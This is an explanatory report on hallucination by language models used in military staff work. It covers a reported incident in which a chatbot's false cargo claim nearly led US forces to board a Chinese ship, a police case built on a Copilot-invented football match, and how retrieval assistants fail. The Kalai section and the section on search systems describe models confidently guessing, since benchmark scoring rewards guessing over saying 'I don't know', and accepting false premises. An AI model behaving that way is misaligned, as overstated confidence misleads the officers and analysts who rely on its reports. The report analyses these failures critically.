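# Hallucination and confabulation when language models support military decisions

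## What is a hallucination, and where do armed forces rely on language models?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of earlier writing. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. Armed forces now use them for staff work as well as office work. Soldiers and civilian employees ask them to find rules in manuals, condense intelligence reports, translate intercepted speech and draft parts of plans. The models write fluently on all of these subjects, but some of what they write is false. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

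People use the word "hallucination" loosely, which matters to an officer deciding how far to trust a tool. Four terms need exact definitions.

- A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact and that is false, or that has no support in the material the user supplied. Example: a planner asks for the load limit of a bridge, and the model answers "60 tonnes" although none of its documents gives a limit.
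- A confabulation is a hallucination that is arbitrary, so that asking again can yield a different false answer. Example: the same bridge carries 60 tonnes on the first try and 45 on the second. Some official documents use the word for every hallucination.
- Faithfulness is agreement between an output and the source behind it, whether or not the source is true. Example: a summary that turns "two vehicles, possibly armoured" into "two tanks" is unfaithful.
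- Factuality is agreement between an output and the world. Example: "the brigade has three battalions" is factual if the brigade has three, whatever the file on it contains.

Faithfulness does not guarantee factuality, because the source itself can be wrong. Suppose a patrol mistakes a line of farm vehicles for an enemy column and reports a column at a crossroads. A model summarizing the day's reports writes that a patrol reported an enemy column there. The summary is faithful to the report even though there was no column, so comparing the two will not reveal the patrol's mistake. A statement can also be factual but unfaithful. If a report omits a local commander's name and the model supplies the right name from its training, an analyst who tries to trace the name to a report will not find it.

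### Why a model guesses

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process does not require checking a record of facts. The draw usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers until its probabilities match the patterns in a very large collection of text. The result is called a "base model". In post-training, they adjust it further so that it answers questions, follows instructions and avoids known faults.

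Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong, which is confabulation in the sense above.

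The proof links writing to a yes-or-no test. Half of the statements in the test come from the true training text, half are random falsehoods, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can take this test, because one can count a statement as "valid" whenever the model's probability for it exceeds a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_iiv is its failure rate on the yes-or-no test ("is it valid?"), and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration, calibration being the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The middle term is small wherever a question has many possible wrong answers, as a birthday has 364. What remains is the doubling: if a model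 fails to separate true from false in 10% of cases of some kind, it will generate falsehoods of that kind at a rate of roughly 20% or more.

Language models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate is at least about equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text, minus small correction terms. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The intuition comes from Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the number of things an observer has seen only once to estimate how much the observer has not seen.

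Kalai and colleagues tested no military facts, but their argument also applies to them because it concerns the form of a fact, whatever its subject. A much-quoted field manual appears many times in public text. The capacity of a minor river crossing, the deputy commander of a militia or the fuel stock of a depot may appear once or never, and a staff officer is likely to ask about such details.

Hallucination is not inevitable, however. A program that held a fixed list of questions and answers, and otherwise put out "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues claim inevitability only for calibrated base models, and post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it does not know. They argue that post-training has not taught this well enough because of how tests are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give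 one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention, so a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains when it does not know. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, including one of graduate-level science questions and one of software repairs, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

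Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner demands. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is right nine times in ten averages 0 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0), the same as if it abstained, and a less accurate model scores higher by abstaining.

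The statistical half of this account is a proof that holds under its stated assumptions. The half about scoring is weaker. Guessing obviously maximises a right-or-wrong score, but the paper reports no trial in which developers changed the scoring and hallucination fell, so it is still unclear how much of the problem the benchmarks explain.

### What hallucination tests have counted

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited the literature on tests for hallucination, covering 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting it as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination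 from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work.

A model's answers "The bridge carries 60 tonnes" and "I am not sure, but perhaps 60 tonnes" may both be wrong, but the second gives a military reader a reason to check. A published hallucination rate that counts both errors the same way makes a cautious model look more dangerous than it is and a confident one look less dangerous.

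Kim and colleagues also tested how rewording a question affects a model's errors. They asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, trivia questions, then repeated each question in up to 30 paraphrases with varying instructions and settings. Of the questions the models first got wrong, they answered 62% correctly under at least one rewording. Kim and colleagues call these errors "semantic illusions". For another 36%, the models never gave the right answer and never expressed uncertainty, and for the remaining 2% they expressed uncertainty at least once. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share with neither a right answer nor any expressed uncertainty fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

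So permission to abstain changed what these models wrote in many of the cases where they had no right answer to give. That is encouraging, but the models were small and the questions were civilian trivia. Rewording a prompt also helps an examiner who has the answer key much more than an officer, who cannot tell which of several phrasings produced the true answer.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, only for errors that no rewording corrects. A false answer that comes back identical every time is a confabulation in their sense, but not in the sense defined above, which covers only arbitrary errors.

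### Errors per claim and errors per document

A hallucination rate is the share of outputs that contain a hallucination, so interpreting it requires knowing what counts as an output. The trivia tests score one short answer at a time, but staff products are longer. An intelligence summary might make 40 separate claims about places, times, units and numbers.

Suppose that each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 67%. The chance of at least one false claim is therefore 1 − 0.99^40, about 33%. The same formula gives the other cases:

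| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 40 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

A seller who advertises a 1% error rate per claim and a tester who finds errors in a third of 40-claim summaries may be describing the same system. To keep the chance of any error in such a summary to 1%, the rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.025%, or one false claim in 4,000.

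Real errors may cluster rather than occur independently, as when one misread unit name makes ten sentences false. At an error rate of 1% per claim, a 40-claim summary contains 0.4 false claims on average, whether or not the errors cluster. But the share of summaries with at least one false claim can range from 1%, if every claim in those summaries is false, to 40%, if no summary has more than one. A commander would probably prefer the errors to be concentrated in a few summaries, since a summary that is wrong throughout is easier to spot than one false claim among 39 true ones.

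Kalai and colleagues count a long answer with one or more falsehoods as a single error, though they concede that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. Neither method reflects how much harm a mistake could do. In these percentages, a wrong date for a parade counts the same as a wrong grid reference.

### Four recurring tasks

Doctrine lookup is the simplest use. Doctrine is a force's published operating principles and procedures, and thousands of regulations and policy documents supplement it. A user asks a question in plain language, and the assistant usually answers by retrieval grounding, in which the software searches a document collection and the model answers from the passages found. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2026), announced that on 26 June 2026 it would begin moving GAMECHANGER, its search engine for more than 50,000 defense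 policy documents, into GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a narrower US Army tool, a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star that uses a curated set of approved guidance to answer recruiters' questions about matters such as waivers for applicants. The correct answer to a lookup question exists in writing, and a patient user can find it.

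In an intelligence summary, the model condenses many reports into a short text for someone who will not read the originals. The summary can fail in faithfulness or factuality, and the reader is unlikely to notice either fault. In this kind of work, a chatbot's false report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Models are attractive here because they are fast. MeriTalk quotes Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, as saying that an agent that drafts spot reports (brief accounts of an event as it happens) cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds for a World Cup security task force. MeriTalk's account gives no figure for the accuracy of the drafts.

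Intercepted messages in a foreign language may be spoken or written. Software transcribes speech, and a model translates the transcript into English, so an error can enter at either step. The person who reads the translation often cannot read the original, and so cannot check one against the other.

The last task is drafting staff estimates and courses of action. A staff estimate is a staff section's running assessment of the facts, assumptions and needs that bear on a commander's decision, and a course of action is one candidate plan. Both mix statements that staff can check today, such as the number of serviceable trucks, with projections of fuel use, marching time or enemy response that they cannot check until the operation is under way. A projection based on a hallucinated truck count can still look like analysis.

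### GenAI.mil and the 2026 strategy

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the Gemini version was cleared for controlled but unclassified information, and that the department offers ChatGPT for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI lists summarising policy and guidance documents among the uses. Going by these descriptions, the platform covers doctrine lookup and unclassified staff work, but not classified intelligence and intercepts, which need other systems.

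Officials have published many figures for GenAI.mil's use, but they do not all measure the same thing. Emil Michael, the Department of War's chief technology officer, counted 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The department's release *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed more than one million unique users two months after the launch. *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, published by The Next Web, described Michael's June figure as daily users. That is hard to reconcile with the CDAO announcement of 26 June, which put the number of people who had ever used the platform at just over 1.6 million, because more than nine in ten of them would have had to use it every day.

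By 1 September the department had counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026). Three weeks later the Pentagon's top AI officer reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026). Either the new products drew in at least 300,000 people within the month, or officials had changed how they counted users. In either case, more than half of the workforce has tried GenAI.mil.

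The CDAO announcement mentions tens of millions of prompts, hundreds of thousands of AI agents and tasks shortened from months to days, but it gives no error rate. If users had asked the platform ten million factual questions and 1% of the answers had been false, that would make 100,000 false answers. The 1% is an illustration, since nobody outside the department can say what the real rate is.

The growth follows from policy. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" force through seven projects. One, GenAI.mil, is to give three million personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels". Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. With these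 two projects, the department's plans cover all four tasks. The Navy seems to be heading the same way. The Decoder describes a strategy for running language models aboard warships and with Marine units, where they must work even when an enemy has cut communications.

The memorandum orders the CDAO to make new models available within 30 days of their public release. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that the department must eliminate, and says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It requires benchmarks for "model objectivity", which it presents as a guard against ideological tuning, and does not mention hallucination.

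If newer models hallucinate less, upgrading quickly spares a force from using a worse model for longer, but it also requires more testing capacity. A hallucination rate belongs to a particular model in a particular set-up, so a test that takes longer than the interval between upgrades describes a model that is no longer in use. The department has been short of staff for related work. Military Times, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), reports findings from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. As of February 2026, the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, and as of April the department had yet to complete 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan.

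## How did a chatbot's false report nearly lead US forces to board a Chinese ship?

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to interpret information about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot's answer was that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst circulated this as an intelligence report, and US forces prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the operation was due, officials looked into the report, found the claim was false and called off the boarding.

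Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on unnamed sources. Many outlets have since retold it without witnesses of their own. Counting their articles as separate confirmation would be circular reporting, where one repeated source is mistaken for several.

### What CNN's sources described

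According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the fullest English retelling, the analyst worked for Special Operations Command and asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. That intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, the chatbot combined open-source (publicly available) information with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). It answered with the false claim about nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

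Some parts of the story have more sources than others. In the CNN text excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. The most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", both came from one person. The Indian Express and TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* each attributed the two phrases to different people, which makes the claims look better supported than they are.

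Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that there is too little public evidence to say whether the boarding would have led to a clash. US forces had stopped cargo from China before. Faucon and Seligman (2025), in *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*, reported that special operations forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in November 2025 and seized goods meant for companies that supply Iran's missile program. AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 US forces seized an Iranian-flagged ship that President Trump said carried "a gift from China", a claim Beijing denied.

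These cases probably made the false report easier to believe. An officer who remembered the November seizure had good reason to think a ship might carry military goods from China to Iran, and so had less reason to ask how the analyst knew.

### What is still unknown

CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the difference may be small, since the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that it was GenAI.mil, but there is no evidence either way.

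The retellings disagree about who combined the classified and public material, which bears on whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government tool. In the Indian Express version, the analyst gave the chatbot a mix of both. That would be possible with any chatbot, though it would be a serious security breach with a commercial one. Hindustan Times, Ynetnews and the long Romanian version in Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* agree that the chatbot combined the material and that the signals intelligence was in government databases. If they are right, the chatbot may have had a connection to classified systems, which would point to a government tool.

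CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and did not say where it was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). No one has published the ship's name or the date of the incident.

The largest gap for anyone trying to learn from the episode is the kind of error the chatbot made. CNN's wording is that it "inaccurately identified the material". Business Today turned this into a claim that the system invented a nonexistent detail, which CNN's account does not establish. At least three errors would fit what is public:

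- Invention. The manifest contained nothing resembling a nuclear component, and the chatbot made one up. Anyone who compared the answer with the manifest would have seen this.
- Misreading. The manifest listed a real item, such as a special alloy or a vacuum pump, and the chatbot treated it as a weapons part although it has ordinary industrial uses. A comparison would find the item on the list, and it would take a specialist to see that the conclusion did not follow.
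- A bad source. An intercepted message or a web page contained a false claim about the cargo, and the chatbot passed it on. The answer would then be faithful to its source, and only independent evidence could expose it.

Misreading seems to fit CNN's wording best, but that guess rests on a single verb. It is also unknown whether the error was a confabulation. If it was, the analyst might have noticed a problem by asking the chatbot again and getting a conflicting answer.

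### Where someone could have caught the error

The claim passed through at least five points at which a person could have stopped it.

1. The first answer. The analyst had the intelligence about the manifest and could have checked the chatbot's conclusion against it, or asked a specialist in nuclear materials. Whether the analyst did either is not public.
2. The formatting. Before asking AI to write the report, the analyst could have marked which statements came from the manifest, which from signals intelligence and which from the chatbot.
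3. The release. A second person could have asked for the evidence before the report went out. TechRadar notes that there is no information on which checks, if any, took place. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before operational use.
4. The receipt. The planners who received the report could have asked Special Operations Command Pacific what its original reporting contained.
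5. The final review before boarding. This is where officials found the error.

Checking was easiest at the start, when one person had the question, the answer and the underlying intelligence in front of them. Aircraft were in the air by the time of the final review.

The formatting step made the later checks harder. A chat window shows that a machine produced the answer and what question prompted it, but a standard intelligence report shows neither unless its author adds them. Reformatting can also remove uncertainty. For example, if the chatbot had written that an item on the manifest "could be used" in a weapons program, the report might have said "the vessel is transporting components of a nuclear weapons program". This example is invented, since nobody has published the report or the chat. CNN's sources said that officials discovered the role of AI only when they dug deeper, so either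 the report didn't disclose it or nobody had noticed the disclosure.

Reformatting also made the report look more authoritative, though it added no evidence. Officers are used to trusting this type of document because an analyst has normally weighed the sources before writing it. The layout made it look as if that had happened here, whether or not it had.

Officials found the error and nobody boarded the ship, but whether that means the system worked depends on why they checked. A compulsory review of the underlying intelligence before every boarding would be a real safeguard, though a late one, whereas a check that happened only because one officer had doubts would have been luck. CNN's extract does not explain why officials checked. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with finding the error, while the extract mentions only "officials".

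One source told CNN that this was not an isolated hallucination in the intelligence community. Nobody can estimate a rate from that remark, because the known cases are mostly ones that somebody caught. A false report that led only to a week of pointless surveillance might never come to light. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI tools have increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. These are insiders' impressions, and nobody has published measurements to support them.

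The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then demanded investigations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access. Their letter refers to a "potential" AI hallucination, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* cautions that the material they released does not independently establish the failures. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the episode in a letter to Trump that asked for a briefing by 11 November.

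### The football match that never took place

A case from British policing is much better documented publicly. In October 2025, on advice from West Midlands Police, a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa the following month. The force's intelligence cited an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United that had never taken place.

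Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI, and attributed the error to a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee to correct himself, explaining that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a commercial AI assistant. The police inspectorate reviewed the force's intelligence, and the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, presented its interim findings to Parliament the same month. She said the force had looked only for evidence to support the ban it wanted. Guildford retired within days.

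Unlike the ship's cargo, the match was easy to check. Anyone could have looked up West Ham's past fixtures in a few minutes, but nobody involved in the decision did so before the ban. According to the inspectorate, the force was looking for support for a decision it already favored. That may be more worrying than the hallucination itself, because people rarely check claims that suit them. Something similar could have happened with the ship, where the false claim fitted recent experience.

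The police case also shows that an organization can quickly lose track of where a statement came from. Months after the ban, while Parliament was asking questions, the head of the force still gave the wrong origin for the claim. A military staff under time pressure would probably have at least as much trouble tracing one sentence in a finished report back to a chatbot, unless the analyst had kept a record of its source.

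### The strike on the school in Minab

The senators' letter mentions the ship incident alongside a US strike in late February 2026 that hit the Shajareh Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Public reports describe a different kind of failure in that strike, in which outdated US targeting data still listed the site as an Iranian naval facility.

The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database. The main database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

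Commanders also had a more general warning. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites earlier CNN reporting that senior commanders bypassed database alerts about severely outdated intelligence on potential Iranian targets. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". The two accounts are compatible, because commanders could see an alert that a file was old without learning that the building had become a school.

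In the wider campaign, Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Palantir's Maven targeting system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the war's first day, according to The Decoder. None of these reports establishes that it proposed the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blame people. Even if a model did propose the site, a proposal based on the database entry would have been faithful to an outdated source. Minab needed current data, a link between the two systems and commanders who acted on the alerts.

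Published death tolls for the strike differ, partly because some count only children.

| Account | Children killed | Total killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 168 | 182 |
| Raskin and Garcia, in FedScoop | 123 | not given |
| The Decoder | about 120 | not given |
| Business Today | more than 120 | more than 150 |
| Albergotti | not given | more than 150 |

The totals are compatible, since 182 is more than 150, but the counts of children are harder to reconcile. The Iranian figures leave 14 adults among the dead, while 120 children out of 150 would leave about 30. No published investigation has settled the matter. Together, these accounts support only the conclusion that the strike killed at least 150 people, about 120 or more of them children.

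The official inquiry has produced no public findings. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. A general from outside US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, then led a separate investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command had not released it by July. By then nobody had ordered the third stage of the assessment, a full intelligence review that the Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation replaced that stage, and that the delay came from examining failures that went back years. In September the three senators asked the inspectors general to examine the strike together with the ship episode, and to determine whether other serious failures in AI-assisted targeting had gone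 undisclosed.

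## How often do assistants that search military manuals still give false answers?

No armed force appears to have published an error rate for a doctrine assistant that is in use. The closest evidence is a 2025 student project, whose results imply that one Air Force assistant scored at most 39% on 12 questions. The other military tests used models that had no manuals to search, and the tests of search systems used civilian questions. So the public evidence is better on where false answers come from than on how often they occur.

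### From manual to answer

Armed forces keep revising their manuals after a model is trained, so the doctrine it learned can become outdated. Retrieval grounding addresses this by looking up passages for each question, but each of its five steps can introduce an error.

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each manual into short passages, because a search that returns one paragraph is more useful than one that returns a whole book. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Air Force Policy and Logistics Compliance*, a student team (Mahawar, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) cut an Air Force manual into passages that averaged 63 words. Cutting passages that short can easily separate a rule from its exception, or a row of figures from its column headings. Park, In and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *SALUTE*, a Korean project that built a defense language model and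 tests for it. They converted US military PDF files into a text format that kept the headings, so that the cuts could follow sections instead of a fixed length.

In the search step, software compares the user's question with every passage. One method counts shared words, and another turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Neither method takes account of which edition is in force. If the old and new versions of a paragraph differ by one number, they match the question about equally well, and the search may return the superseded one unless someone has removed it or the software filters by date. Keeping the collection current is a large job for the Department of the Air Force, which has more than 11,400 regulatory publications, according to Mahawar and colleagues.

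The search can also return a rule from another service that uses the same word with a different meaning. Suppose an Army lieutenant asks whether a captain can approve a request, and the best match is a Navy regulation that says a captain can. A Navy captain ranks with an Army colonel, three grades above an Army captain, so an answer that accurately repeated the regulation would be wrong for the lieutenant.

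Mahawar and colleagues measured how well search models rank passages using mean reciprocal rank. Each question's score is 1 divided by the position of the first correct passage, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1, and the scores are then averaged. Their best search model scored 0.418 on a test of 17 questions, and re-ranking the results with a second model raised this to 0.528. Even after re-ranking, a correct passage came first for at most eight questions, because nine first places alone would have given an average of 0.529. The software usually gives the language model several passages, so a correct passage can still reach it without ranking first, but the model never sees passages below the cut-off.

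A cut-off on the number of passages also causes trouble with questions that ask for everything on a subject. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, tested retrieval on a long document with questions that included "What sections mention the military health system?" If the software gives the model only five passages and nine sections mention the health system, the model can list five at most, and the list will look complete.

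In the answering step, the model receives the question and the passages and writes a reply, which can mix what the passages state with what the model remembers from training. When the search finds nothing useful, the model should abstain, but it may answer from memory instead. Some designers have the model answer from memory deliberately, to save time. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a civilian system in which the model first answers from memory, and the software skips the search if the answer passes a set of checks and reaches a confidence threshold. That would be a poor design for doctrine, because a model can be very confident about a rule that may have changed since its developers collected the training text.

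Finally, the assistant cites its source. Retrieval makes it much easier to cite a real document, but the cited paragraph may not support the claim. A reader who sees a valid manual number and paragraph number may not check the passage. Software can compare each claim with its cited passage, but it also makes mistakes. All of these errors can happen without tampering, and an adversary who planted a false document in the collection could cause others.

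### A question about self-defense

One rule of engagement is a good example because its second half limits the first. According to *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), force used in self-defense may exceed the means and intensity of the hostile act, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is required. Suppose a platoon leader asks an assistant, "If someone attacks us, may we use more force than they did?" The failure described next is hypothetical, but an ordinary fault could cause it.

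The software has cut the rules into 60-word passages, and one cut falls just before "but". The first passage ends with the permission, and the second opens with the limit, followed by several lines on another subject. The first passage closely resembles the platoon leader's question, so it ranks first. The second is mostly about something else, so it ranks sixth, and the software gives the model only the top five. The model replies, "Yes. You may exceed the means and intensity of the attack, and the rules set no further limit." It cites the correct document and paragraph.

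The first half of that reply is accurate, but the second half is a hallucination, because a limit may exist even if the passage doesn't mention one. If the platoon leader clicks on the citation and sees only the stored passage, the reply looks right, whereas the full paragraph would quickly reveal the error.

If the model had stopped after "the means and intensity of the attack", every statement in its reply would have been true and supported by the source, so a test that counts false claims would have found none. The platoon leader would still not have known about the limit. Hallucination rates don't count such omissions, which may be as dangerous as false claims in rules about force.

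Developers commonly address this by letting neighboring passages overlap or by fetching the whole paragraph around any passage that matches. Either remedy would probably have made this answer correct, but neither helps when the exception is in another chapter or manual.

### A test question from an outdated manual

The Army's Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth writes the manuals that such assistants search, and its staff now use AI tools. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026), an Army press article, reports that an AI tool wrote a question for a doctrine test from an outdated manual. The person creating the test caught the error only because they were an expert on the topic. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, one of the doctrine writers, said that models also invent facts and confuse source materials.

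The article doesn't explain how the old manual got into the question. DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* (2026) adds that it was unclear which data the tools drew on. Most likely, either the old manual was still in the document collection and the search returned it, or the model wrote the question from memory and its training text included the old edition. The directorate could fix the first problem by removing old editions from the collection, but fixing the second would require the model to abstain whenever the search found nothing.

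This one anecdote doesn't show how often these errors happen, but I would still weigh it heavily because the people involved know Army doctrine about as well as anyone does. A new lieutenant using the same tool would have had little chance of noticing the error. A wrong test question also does more lasting harm than a wrong answer to one user, since every student who takes the test may learn the old rule.

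McMahan compares the tools to a "resourceful and motivated young officer who might not know all the information". The directorate is training one AI specialist for each of its divisions, and its director, Richard Creed, said that humans would review every line a model produces. That review matters more here than in most offices because, if a false sentence got into a published manual, every assistant that searched the manual could repeat it with a correct citation.

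### What the Air Force studies measured

NIPRGPT was the Air Force's assistant. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) describes it as a platform that grounded its answers in retrieved documents and had official authorization to operate. It was therefore a fielded system of the kind this section covers, although people also used it for other purposes.

Mahawar and colleagues considered NIPRGPT slow and prone to hallucination, and set out to build a faster system. The team, mainly high-school students, worked with George Mason University and an Air Force officer. Their system ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They published its accuracy only as a percentage of NIPRGPT's.

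- On 10 questions about one Air Force manual, the students' system reached 87.8% of NIPRGPT's accuracy, so NIPRGPT was slightly better.
- On 12 questions about another Air Force publication, it reached 255.56% of NIPRGPT's accuracy.

The second result implies that NIPRGPT's accuracy on those questions was at most about 39% (100 ÷ 2.5556), since no system can exceed 100%.

I would not quote that as NIPRGPT's error rate. Twelve questions are very few, and the people who chose them were testing their own competing product. A miss may have been a false statement, an incomplete answer or an admission that NIPRGPT had found nothing, and only the first would be a hallucination. Mahawar and colleagues also do not state whether NIPRGPT had a copy of the publication to search. The more useful finding is that the same assistant was ahead on one document and far behind on the other, so a single error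 rate for "Air Force policy" would be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular manual.

Air University, the Air Force's center for professional education, has no better figure. Its *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* is a research question from two Air Force units about how to add new datasets to a model while minimizing hallucinations and keeping answers traceable to their sources. It summarizes two student papers from 2025. Capt. Jonathan Nicholson recommended retrieval because a model's own knowledge goes stale, and described NIPRGPT as a successful baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the students' verdict. He also wanted the services to pause wide deployment until research had solved the problems of cost, data and security.

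For his thesis, Andrew Keith tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek on a different task, categorizing the political objectives of historical wars. ChatGPT agreed with a human research team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. Historians could reasonably disagree about some of those objectives, so the disagreements are not all errors, let alone hallucinations. Neither paper, as Air University summarizes it, reports how often a retrieval system gave a false answer.

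### Search systems outside the military

Haque and colleagues tested their system on 650 questions from five public collections, covering biographies, current events, general knowledge, statistics and popular myths. They used Llama 3.1 8B, the same small model the Air Force students used. A second language model judged the system's answers against those the small model gave without search.

Retrieval helped a great deal. On questions about who held a post between two dates, the judge preferred the searching system 83.7% of the time. But even with a search step, a filter for irrelevant documents and a final check on each claim, the system produced a good deal of text that its sources did not support. Groundedness, a measure of how well the evidence supported the answers, was only 78.8% to 86.4% on questions that called for a factual answer. An unsupported detail can still be true, so these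 scores don't mean that 14 to 21 of every hundred answers were false.

Haque and colleagues call the persistent failure "false-premise overclaiming". The system often accepted a false assumption in a question when it should have rejected it. In the current-events collection, 39% of questions had a premise that was false or still unresolved. A military example might be "Which paragraph lets a company commander waive this inspection?" when no paragraph does. The search will return passages about inspections and waivers, since those are the closest matches, and the model can then build a wrong answer from them.

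The percentages don't apply to military systems, because the questions were civilian, the judge was a language model, and a larger model would probably do better. But military systems probably share the false-premise problem, which depends on the form of the question rather than its subject. Staff officers under pressure often ask which authority permits something they already plan to do, and that question assumes such an authority exists.

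### What models remember without the manuals

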